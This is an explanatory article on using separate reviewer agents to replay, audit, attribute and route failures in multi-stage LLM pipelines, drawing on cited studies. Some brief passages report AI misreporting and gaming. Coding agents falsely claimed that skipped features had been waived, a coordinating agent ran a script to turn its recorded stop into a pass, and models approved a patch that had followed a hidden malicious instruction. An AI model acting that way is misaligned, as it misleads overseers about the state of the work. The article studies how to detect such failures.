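# Using a separate reviewer agent to replay, audit and route failures in multi-stage LLM pipelines

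## What does a separate reviewer agent do in a multi-stage pipeline?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text, including computer code, in response to text. An agent is an LLM that can also call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and act on the results. A pipeline is a system that splits a task into stages, at least some of which use LLMs, and runs them in order so that each stage works from the previous stage's output. An artifact is a stage's output, such as a plan, a data table, a program or a report. The specification is the set of requirements an output must satisfy, from the user's original request down to the format of a single stage's output.

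A reviewer agent checks the work of another model or agent, the producer. It has its own context, so it starts without the producer's conversation, and it does not edit the work. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) rebuilt ten Linux utility programs with a five-stage pipeline that included such reviewers. One stage turned each program's manual into a checklist and tests, two designed and wrote the program, and two audited it, each from a clean context.

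### How an early error reaches the end

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline of four agents for financial analysis. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The later agents do their jobs using this wrong figure. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from it, the writer attributes the rise to supply chains, and the reviewer, which cannot see the filings, approves the well-argued report.

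To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures just after the first stage and asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims in each stage's output. It caught 72.0% of them in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. The detection rate of a number-matching program with access to the reference figures also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. Part of the drop may be due to the writer leaving out some of the wrong figures, since a checker can't catch figures that aren't there.

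A second experiment compared different placements of the number-matching check. With no check, 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the end, compared with 58.4% with one check after the last stage and 16.2% with a check after every handoff. The final check could only flag errors, not send work back, so the comparison doesn't show how well a final reviewer does when it has the source documents and can return work to the stage that went wrong.

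How often the early stages make errors depends heavily on the task. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) counted the errors the planning stage introduced. With GPT-4o as planner, the rate was 11.02% on code generation and 40.49% on AGIEval, a set of exam questions.

### The four jobs

Published systems implement different parts of the reviewer's job under different names. The full job consists of replay, audit, attribution and routing. To do it, the reviewer needs the user's request, the original sources, each stage's specification and artifact, a record of what each model and tool received and returned, a limit on repairs, and the name of a person who takes the cases it cannot settle.

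1. Replay. Run the produced artifact again and look at the result (re-execution). If the cause may lie further back, reconstruct the pipeline's own run from the record, up to a chosen step (run replay).
2. Audit. Check the output against its specification, by fixed tests, by execution or by a model's judgement, going back as far as the original request and sources. If everything holds, the verdict is *accept*; stop. If the specification is ambiguous or contradicts itself, the verdict is *escalate*; hand the case to the person and stop.
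3. Attribution. Name the stage responsible. The target is the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.
4. Routing. If repairs remain, the verdict is *return*: send the finding to the responsible stage, run that stage and all later ones again, and go back to replay. If none remain, *escalate* and stop.

With a limit of *k* repairs, the reviewer checks the work at most *k* + 1 times, and the loop ends when the work is accepted or passed to a person.

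Here, "audit" means a computational check inside a pipeline. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) uses the word in the same way and warns against confusing such a check with an independent institutional audit. It also treats detecting a fault and recovering from it as separate outcomes, which is why the algorithm continues after the audit.

The loop returns to the replay step after every repair because a repair can cause new failures. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a reviewer's suggested correction to a program introduced a new error, which the next execution exposed.

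The three verdicts match those of Shafique and colleagues, whose auditor could accept a program, return it to the coding stage or escalate an ambiguity in the manual to the human operator. They capped the security audits at 20 but repeated the audits against the manual until acceptance, and their version of the build tool *make* went through more than 20 of those. Other systems stop sooner. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues describe a pipeline that rebuilds reported accidents with AI agents and hands a build to a person if it still fails a check after three repairs. *RELAY* (2026), a system that restores old software builds, ends its rule-based repairs early if two attempts in a row produce the same failure.

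*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises naming the person or role that decides escalated cases, because without an owner a case cannot end in an accountable verdict. Few cases may need escalation. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), the researchers had to settle two runs in which the auditor could not resolve a mismatch with the published paper. They also gave five runs an extra audit round, and three of those then passed, so a fixed limit on rounds will sometimes stop runs that would have passed with one more.

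### An invented example: the refund cap

In an invented example, a shop refunds damaged goods at the purchase price, up to $500 per order. A four-stage pipeline calculates what the shop owes on three orders, priced at $30, $120 and $640. The first stage extracts the refund rules from the shop's policy into a table, but mistakenly records the cap as $50. The second plans to refund the price or the cap, whichever is lower, for each order. The third writes a script that does this. The fourth reports that every refund respects the cap and that the shop owes $130, instead of the correct total of $650.

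The reviewer first replays the script and gets $130 again. The matching result rules out a random error or a misreported output, but little else. The record of the run also includes the rules table as the planning stage received it.

In the audit, the report matches the script's output, the script matches the plan, and the plan uses the table correctly. A reviewer that took the plan as its specification would accept the result. Only a comparison with the original policy reveals that the refund cap is $50 when it should be $500. Even then, a spot check could miss the error if it used the $30 order, which gets the same refund under either cap.

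Reviewers in real pipelines also check work against the original input. *QPipe* (2026), which generates programs for quantum computers, gives its review agent the user's original requirement along with the plan and the code, because code can run and still violate the requirement. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), a producer had to recover embossed text from a 3D printer's toolpath and wrote a capital Z that should have been lowercase. The reviewer redrew the letters from the original file, found the error and asked for that one correction.

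To attribute a failure, the reviewer looks for the earliest artifact that disagrees with its own input. Here that is the rules table, since the script and the report reflect the wrong cap but are consistent with their inputs. To test this, the reviewer changes the cap to $500 in a copy of the table, runs the later stages from there and gets $650, which confirms extraction as the decisive step. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) similarly labels each failed run by its earliest failed stage, so that a failed test at the end does not hide an earlier mistake.

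The reviewer sends the failure to the extraction stage, with the sentence from the policy and the wrong table entry, and the three later stages then run again. The script-writing stage, where the bad total first appears, could correct the total by writing 500 into the script, but the table would still contain $50 for the next job that reads it. *HerAgent* (2026), which sets up software environments for coding agents, instead starts its repairs in the block that failed, and goes back to an earlier block if the evidence points there or the repair budget runs out.

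If the limit is two repairs, the case goes to a person after a third failed review. A policy that says $500 in one clause and $50 in another should go to a person immediately, because rereading it won't settle which figure the shop meant.

### Self-checks, judges and tests

The simplest alternative to a reviewer is to tell the producer to check its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared a separate critic with three forms of self-checking: instructions at the start, reminders along the way, and a forced recheck at the end. The critic starts in a fresh context with the task description, can run its own checks in the producer's workspace, and has no permission to change the deliverable. It brought the best gains for its cost of the four approaches, 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on average on one set of command-line tasks. *EAIR* (2026) also separates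 these roles for repairs, with one agent changing a faulty workflow and another deciding whether the change is acceptable.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a shared conversation distorts judgement. Models rated the same action either in a fresh context or as a follow-up to having produced it. In the follow-up, they tended to rate their own work as safer and more correct. In one setting they were five times as likely to approve a code patch that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. The bias came from the position in the conversation; telling a model outright that it wrote the code had little effect.

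A fresh context may not be enough, though. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four kinds of independence: the reviewer does not see the producer's conversation, has no memory of earlier review rounds, is not subordinate to the producer, or is a different model. On 30 artifacts with 150 planted errors, the same model scored 28.6% when reviewing in a new session and 27.1% in the old one, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. The difference was not significant. The comparison is not clean, because the new session also lacked the original request, and Song could not verify some of the same-model records. Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from a new session alone.

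A reviewer agent in a multi-stage pipeline gathers evidence before it judges the work. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of judge, which can reread files, query a database or rerun critical steps, with one that receives a fixed packet of material and returns a verdict. The reviewer also has to identify which stage to run again, because a score such as four out of ten doesn't show that.

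Ordinary software tests compare a program's behaviour on chosen inputs with expected results. They take few resources to run and are repeatable, so a reviewer should use them, but they reflect their writer's assumptions. Tests written from the faulty refund table would pass only if the program applied the $50 cap. Shafique and colleagues' rebuilt version of the file viewer *less* passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests even though it accepted eleven command-line options and did nothing with them. Four rounds of audit also missed the unused options, so a reviewer can miss the same faults as its tests.

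### Early work on self-correction

In early experiments, the same model wrote and reviewed the work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model criticise and rewrite its own draft for up to four rounds, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. On mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some earlier gains on reasoning had depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Without those answers, one round of self-correction lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 91.5% on school mathematics problems and GPT-3.5's from 75.8% to 38.1% on commonsense questions. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) added a search engine and a code interpreter.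 On the same kind of mathematics problems, self-correction raised an early GPT-3.5 model's accuracy from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and lowered it to 68.3% without it. All these models are now several generations old.

Newer models gain more from unaided self-correction, but the gains are uneven. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that a second pass removed an average of about 66% of errors on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. It made correct answers wrong in at most 2.1% of those puzzles, but in up to 13.25% of the questions on a harder reasoning benchmark. Zhang (2026) studied 29 models with downloadable weights in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* and found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes-or-no reading questions and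 10 of the 28 tested on school mathematics.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A reviewer can err in two directions, and a single accuracy figure hides which. The possible outcomes form a two-by-two table:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| Output is wrong | false acceptance | correct rejection |

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it passes, or one minus recall. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A *return* verdict counts as a rejection. Escalations need a separate count because a person decides them.

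In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), one model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer from another model family rejected 27 of the 48 wrong answers (56% recall) and 1 of the 52 correct ones (a 2% false-rejection rate). Of the 72 answers it accepted, 21 (29%) were wrong. Some of those acceptances were not real judgements, because Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as acceptances and 16% of this reviewer's output was unreadable.

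A reviewer's recall means little without its false-rejection rate, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a recall of 100%. A correct rejection also does not guarantee a correct result. Tanveer sorts the outcomes of a rejection into repair (a wrong answer becomes right), damage (a right answer becomes wrong), no change, and miscorrection (the producer replaces one wrong answer with another).

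## How can a run be replayed when models and tools do not repeat themselves?

Re-executing an artifact such as a script can show that it crashes, that its output varies, or that the report misstates its output, but not why the pipeline wrote the script that way. To investigate why, the reviewer needs a run replay, which uses recorded model and tool responses to show what each stage received. If the later stages then run live, the replay also shows how they handle the same input or a corrected one.

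Restarting the pipeline with the same request often fails to reconstruct the original run, even with identical settings.

### Why the same request gives different results

An LLM can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word), and at zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent an open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

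The cause is rounding combined with batching. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the small differences spread through the model's layers and from one token to the next. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

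Server operators can prevent this by using code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it runs more slowly. With this code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of a later version at about 34%. People who use a hosted model have less control, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed (the number that starts its random choices) does repeat exactly.

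A reviewer's output can also vary between runs, because the reviewer is a model too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM judges and regression tests among the uses that rely on temperature-zero output being repeatable, although it isn't.

Even a repeatable model would not make a pipeline repeatable. Search results and databases change, and a web service that worked yesterday may reject a request today because it has received too many. Runs also depend on hidden state, which is anything that affects a run but isn't recorded, such as the current time or a random number generator's position in its sequence.

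### Recording a run and replaying part of it

The usual answer is to record the unpredictable parts and play them back. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system called SymTrace that does this for groups of cooperating agents. It works in five steps:

1. Record. During the original run, SymTrace intercepts every request to a model or tool, lets it through, and stores it with its response.
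2. Store the order and the dependencies. A graph holds which events depended on which. A separate list holds the order in which they happened, because the graph alone may allow several orders.
3. Restart the system with the same task, starting state and configuration.
4. Match each request before answering it. When the restarted system calls a model or tool, SymTrace compares the call's position and content with the next record. If they match, it returns the recorded response. If not, the replay stops at this first difference.
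5. Go live at the chosen step. SymTrace can add a repair instruction to that step's request. It then sends the request to the real model, and everything afterwards runs live.

SymTrace doesn't save the system's internal memory. The system's own code rebuilds it by processing the same responses in the same order.

This works only if the task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed, and the system's own code behaves the same way when it gets the same responses. The record must include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. SymTrace must also check each request before returning the stored response, and compare each rebuilt step with the original.

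Replaying a recorded tool result doesn't repeat the change the tool made to an outside system. Suppose an early step created a calendar entry and a later step edits it. The replay returns the recorded message that the entry exists but doesn't create the entry, so the later step, which runs live, finds nothing to edit. The operator has to reset the environment and repeat the write safely, restore a saved copy of the service, or start from a step that doesn't depend on such a write.

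### Does replay bring the failure back?

Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks, all with the same model at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. In each failed run, human annotators marked the earliest step at which someone could have acted on an error that led to the failure. The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the whole task and three times by replaying the run up to the marked step and continuing live from there.

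A plain rerun reproduced the failure in 67.97% of attempts, and a replay did so in 80.78%. The failure recurred in all three attempts for 41.42% of cases with reruns and 52.43% with replay.

Replay fell short of 100% partly because the live model takes over just before the failure and has to make the same mistake again. In 71% of cases, replay also had only two or three recorded steps to reuse. Its advantage over a plain rerun was 9.8 percentage points in these cases, compared with 25.7 points in cases with at least nine steps. Tool responses also varied. In one case, Wikipedia replied normally during the original run but returned a rate-limit error during the replay.

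An LLM judge decided whether two failures were the same, which adds some uncertainty. Luan and colleagues manually checked 72 of its decisions and confirmed five mistakes, all of them reproductions the judge had missed. The true reproduction rates are therefore probably a little higher for both methods.

### Why a successful rerun may be luck

The same study compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures. Three reran the whole task up to three times, stopping at the first success. The other three replayed the run up to a given step and continued with live execution from there, with only one attempt.

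| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole task | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the system reflects on its failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with advice from a separate critic | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay, then go live at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay, then go live at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay, then intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

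The critic received only the failed final output, and its advice applied to a completely new run. The differences between rerunning with this advice and rerunning without it were small and not statistically significant, so a reviewer that works this way may add little beyond another attempt.

The method behind the 20.15% looked for the faulty step without using the annotators' marks, which would have given it an unfair advantage. Fixed rules and an LLM judge checked each step as it finished for four symptoms: breaking a constraint of the task, repeating actions without progress, leaving an error unresolved, and acting inconsistently with the plan or earlier results. When the judge's suspicion score passed a threshold, the system stopped the run, replayed it to that point and added an instruction suited to the symptom.

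The low success rate at random steps shows that replay alone doesn't explain the gain. But the targeted method used both a better-chosen step and a specific instruction, and the experiment didn't test them separately. The repair experiment also used only runs that had failed, so it doesn't show how often the judge would interrupt a run that was going well.

Plain reruns sometimes succeed, so one success after a change is weak evidence that the change worked. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same configuration. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. More attempts also make a lucky success more likely. A task with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three.

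A rerun can pass without fixing the original problem. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and it failed because the web pages it extracted didn't contain the weather records. When rerun without feedback, it answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted as correct, but admitted that it had relied on general historical patterns. In the two reruns with feedback, it replied that it couldn't determine the rate, which failed the task but described the evidence more honestly.

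A reviewer that returns work for repair faces the same problem. It can show that a repair helps only if the repair does better than the same number of reruns without it, and the new run contains the evidence that the old one lacked.

### Testing new code against an old run

SymTrace replays everything before one step and runs everything after it live. Sometimes a developer needs a different split, for example to keep a model's bad decision fixed while testing whether a new safety check catches it. Chawla and Koul (2026) call this cut-point replay in *Chronicle*. The developer marks each point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next, and Chronicle records the input and output there. In a later test, the developer chooses which of these calls run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs.

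In one incident, a user wanted to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the agent read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The repair adds a limit to the tool that places orders. The test replays the model's faulty order from the record, then runs the tool and the model's next call live. It fails if the sale goes through, as it does with the old tool, and passes when the new limit blocks the sale.

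Replaying every response would be useless here because the tool would never run, and the test would return the recorded sale whether or not the new code had a limit. On all six incidents in the benchmark, this baseline failed the faulty code, the repaired code and a harmless edit. Cut-point replay failed only the faulty code each time.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small automatic changes to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would catch. Cut-point tests caught 51 and the baseline caught none. Of the 141 changes the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference to the tool's decision on the recorded input, and the other 31 affected only details the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. Such a test is narrow, as the 110 changes show, because one recorded incident exercises only one input.

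The evidence is limited because the models in the six incidents were simulations with fixed responses, and the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would find in a real pipeline.

Chronicle stops if a replayed call happens more or fewer times than in the record, but it doesn't detect a change in call order if the counts stay the same. If the developer forgot to mark an unpredictable call, Chronicle runs it live without warning.

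### What different replays promise

The word "replay" covers very different operations. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agent runs, offers five modes, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes in an October technical report:

| Mode | What runs again | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | nothing | a read-only view of the record |
| Semantic | nothing | a text-similarity score for the recorded responses |
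| Exact | nothing | a report on whether the record has a fixed environment and a seed for every model call |
| Mocked | the recorded command | a new run that uses recorded model responses and some recorded tool results |
| Intervention (experimental) | the recorded command | a new run with some model responses replaced |

The modes' names alone don't reliably indicate how a replay works. In the version that Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) evaluated a month earlier, the exact and semantic modes both ran the agent again with a live model.

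That evaluation also shows why a replay has to cover tools as well as models. Mocked replay made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of the ten workloads ran to completion, because the system replayed the models' responses and not the tools'. The October version can return recorded results for some tools, though Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet measured how much this helps. By default it stops if a call has no recorded response or if a recorded response goes unused. The operator has to authorize tool calls outside the record by type of effect, such as reading data, writing data or affecting an outside service. Without such a rule, replaying a stage that sends payments could send them twice.

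A second choice is what to compare after the replay, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol for this. The tester first states what stays fixed. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so both the agent and the data can vary. In a controlled replay, the tools return frozen responses, and the tester needs a rule for calls that have no frozen response. The tester then chooses a level of comparison: the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, the inputs to each tool, or the results as well.

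How consistent repeated runs appear depends heavily on whether one compares their decisions or their tool calls. Khatchadourian examined 2,957 recorded runs on two invented financial tasks, using models that are now more than a year old. On the task of handling faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only the first also called the tool that alerts a person, a difference that comparing decisions alone would miss.

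Some of the agreement may also be an artefact. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in the default for this task, "quarantine", and the records don't show where this happened.

The agreement rate also depends on the number of trials. An agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has about a 73% chance of giving the same answer every time in three trials, but about a 43% chance in eight. Agreement rates are comparable only when the number of trials is the same.

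### Hidden state and the tests for success

A replay can pass every check and still differ from the original run. Liu and Lu (2026) studied this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* using AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated phone, music and payment apps. They re-executed the agents' recorded code from 71 failed runs in an old archive, for a total of 284 replays. The replays used no model, so every difference came from the environment or the checking.

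A replay passed if its printed output, database changes and test results all matched the original in two separate attempts. With the benchmark's declared settings, including a random seed set at the start, 42 of the 71 runs passed. With the random number generator reset before every interaction, 68 passed.

Most of that gap of 26 came from differences in the printed text about when a login expires, which appeared in 25 of the rejected runs. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the gap shrank to four, and with test results alone it disappeared. Ignoring the text is safe for recorded code, which does the same thing regardless of the text, but a live agent might read the different text and act on it.

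In the remaining four runs, the printed output and test results matched, but the phone app's database did not. The benchmark's tests check what the task requires, so they can miss other changes to the data. A reviewer that confirms a replay only by its pass or fail result would accept all four, and a later stage might then work from different data.

Even replays with matching databases could still behave differently. For one run, both settings gave replays that passed every check and had identical databases. Liu and Lu then sent each replay the same request for a password-reset code. Both printed the same reply but stored different data, because their random number generators were at different points in their sequences. Setting the generators to the same point removed the difference. In another test on the same run, a program logged out of the current session and tried to use the first one.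 This worked in one replay, but in the other the two sessions shared a login credential, which logging out had cancelled, so the app refused access.

The tests for success can also distort the comparison. In ten runs, the replay appeared to have failed because the researchers exported the databases after running the tests, which had redirected the export to the wrong copy. When they exported from the original copy, all ten matched. It is safer to save the replay's state before testing it.

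These results come from one old version of one benchmark, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. SymTrace's stricter request matching might also have caught the difference between the two login replays, because their earlier requests carried different credentials. Liu and Lu didn't test this.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found the same kind of hidden state in a different benchmark. They saved 24 states partway through a task in which tools fail at random, restored five copies of each, and continued with a fixed set of actions and no model. With the same seed, the copies agreed with each other in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the random number generator's position,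 and adding it removed every difference. Checking the final grades would have missed the problem because they were always the same, and so would comparing the copies only with each other. To detect it, the copies had to be compared with the original run or with a separate run rebuilt from the start.

### Repeatable does not mean correct

A perfect replay shows only that the same conditions produce the same result. As Khatchadourian puts it, "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement". One text-only model in that study gave the same decision in all eight trials of all 50 compliance cases. It never called a tool, so it made those decisions without checking the sanctions list or the customer's profile. The faulty refund script would also return $130 on every replay.

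## How does a reviewer check an output against its specification?

An audit of a result such as the $130 refund total can combine several kinds of check. It makes sense to run the most mechanical checks first, because they take little compute and usually give the same answer every time, and then use a model's judgement only for the questions they leave unanswered.

| Check | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
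|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | missing fields, text in place of a number, unreadable files | wrong values in the right fields |
| File existence and provenance | missing files, undeclared changes, results that the submitted code didn't produce | faults in the code itself |
| Existing tests | behaviour that breaks a written expectation | behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Execution on new inputs | crashes, hangs and wrong results outside the existing tests | wrong results when nobody knows the right one |
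| Comparison with source material | invented or miscopied values | errors in the source |
| A model's judgement of meaning | missing requirements, misread instructions, unsupported claims | anything the model itself misreads or overlooks |

### Format, files and provenance

A schema is a machine-readable description of an output's structure, such as which fields it needs and which hold numbers. Many providers can now force a model's output to fit a schema, but the content can still be wrong. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) gave four open-weight models 300 invented restaurant orders. With the schema enforced, every output had a valid structure. The best model got the whole order exactly right in 81.3% of cases, and the other three in 2.0% to 36.0%. When a customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, one model ordered avocado in both. The weakest model accepted an order that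 it should have refused or queried in 41.7% of cases, including peanut-based noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Unlike a schema, a check against the menu and the allergy rules could catch that error.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, found a similar gap when 21 models extracted data from documents. Nearly all the output fitted the schema, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on ordinary text. Some of the gap comes from wording, because the scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American".

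Format checks can also reject correct answers. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers a large collection of agent benchmarks, has a separate failure category for answers that are at least partly right but have the wrong form, such as 4.0 instead of 4. If the reviewer reports these as format errors, the producer doesn't have to redo correct work.

The reviewer next checks whether the files exist and where they came from. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in other code. Its verifier ignores any compiled program the agent supplies and rebuilds it from the source code in a clean workspace, so the result can't come from a leftover file. The review agent in *GameLogicBench* (2026) has to rerun every measurement, because reported figures had disagreed with measured ones more than once.

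A file inventory can reveal changes that no task called for. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a workflow in which a coordinating agent lists each file's path, size and modification time after every block of tasks and compares the list with the one from the start. The agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a cloud-storage program, whose changes the inventory couldn't distinguish from an agent's. The coordinating agent also decided how to respond to its own findings, and it stopped work because of the check in only four of the 11 cases. In another, it recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass, but the script edited the wrong row.

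### Tests and new inputs

Tests can only reject behaviour that they exercise, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against treating a program's supplied tests as its specification. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds harder tests to a benchmark of software repairs and describes patches that passed the original tests but fail the new ones. One patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed only some of the ways the library creates a certain object. The original tests used the common ways, so the patch passed.

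The record of a test run can be wrong too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit that corrected the software that reads test logs. That correction alone changed the outcomes of 64 patches on one benchmark and 79 on another that overlaps with it. A reviewer should therefore run the tests itself and look at the raw output.

If a trusted version of the program exists, a reviewer can use differential testing, running both versions on new inputs and comparing the results. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, all the developers' available tests exposed 68 of 877 patches as wrong, while differential tests flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. But a difference isn't always an error, because the right result for an input may be unclear, or the trusted version may do something its developers never specifically intended.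 In a manual check of 77 flagged patches, 22 were wrong, four were right and 51 remained uncertain.

Most pipelines have no trusted version to compare against, so the reviewer has to write its own tests. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this is worth trying. An agent had to make a feature of Django, a web framework, reject any value other than True or False. Its patch checked whether the value was in the list (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1. Running the patch with 1 as the input reveals this error, which is easy to miss when reading the code.

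In one system, a model writes a test from the bug report and the patch. The system runs the test on the old code and keeps it only if it fails because the requested behaviour is missing, then runs it on the patched code. In an evaluation on 121 patches, 82% of those that failed such a test were wrong, but only 30% of those that passed were right. Both figures are close to the base rates, since 74% of all the patches were wrong and 26% were right. They also rest on few cases, because the automatic checks settled only 36. The other 85 went to a small model that read the evidence and caused 19 of the 21 false rejections.

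Guo and colleagues also tested how reviewers use better evidence. When GPT-4.1 received an organised but unchecked summary of the changes and possible omissions, it rejected 69% of the wrong patches but also 62% of the right ones. When it received the results of the benchmark's official tests, it judged every patch correctly. Those tests defined which patches counted as right, so this shows only that the model could use a decisive result when given one.

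### Comparison with the source and judgement of meaning

When the output is a table or a report, the reviewer can compare it with the material the producer worked from. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes a system that first checks the format of extracted data and then checks that each value occurs in the document's text. The second check catches invented values but misses real values in the wrong field. In the refund example, it would catch the $50 cap only if the policy didn't mention $50 anywhere else. Otherwise the reviewer has to find the sentence that sets the cap and understand it, which takes a model or a person. A value can also match the source and still be wrong if the source itself is damaged.

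A model can judge meaning, but it can also pass work that only looks right. Zhang and colleagues tested a critic whose instructions are meant to prevent this. For each requirement, the critic must run its own check and record the result. Reading the work without noticing a problem doesn't count as a check. If people will look at the output, the critic must view it as they would. If the output is interactive, the critic must click or type something and confirm that it responds. The critic must not write its own version of the work, because that would test the critic's code instead of the producer's.

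### An audit of ten rebuilt Linux programs

Shafique and colleagues rebuilt ten Linux programs with a pipeline that combines most of these checks and uses each program's manual as the specification. The checklist drawn from each manual has one item for each documented behaviour, and each item has its own tests.

The auditor starts from a clean context, reads the source code, builds the program and runs it on inputs it selects. It then compares what it finds with the manual, the checklist, the tests and the design documents. It looks for missing features, behaviour that departs from the manual, mishandled cases, unsafe assumptions and visible memory errors. It accepts the program only if it finds no missing features and no departures from the manual. If a required behaviour is missing or wrong, the verdict is *kick back*, and the coding agent repairs the program before another audit. If the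 manual is ambiguous, the verdict is *escalate*.

The job is finished only when the output has an *accept* verdict, the program builds cleanly and passes all the tests, and each checklist item is either implemented or explicitly deferred because it doesn't apply to the target system. Deferrals need checking because coding agents sometimes skipped a feature and falsely claimed that it had been waived.

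A second auditor then uses tools such as memory checkers to look for security faults. In the file viewer *less*, one of these tools found more than 200 uses of uninitialised memory. Every repaired program goes back through the first audit before the next security audit.

The audits found many real faults, but one *accept* verdict turned out to be weak evidence. The search tool *grep* lacked an option described in its manual, and four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's tests all failed to detect the omission. Another audit of *grep* wrongly concluded that the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, which the manual defines as no limit. The coding agent made the change, but the next auditor reread the manual and had it reversed.

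The rebuilt *make* had been through more than 20 audits and passed all the agents' tests, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it. Adding the missing features took about another week.

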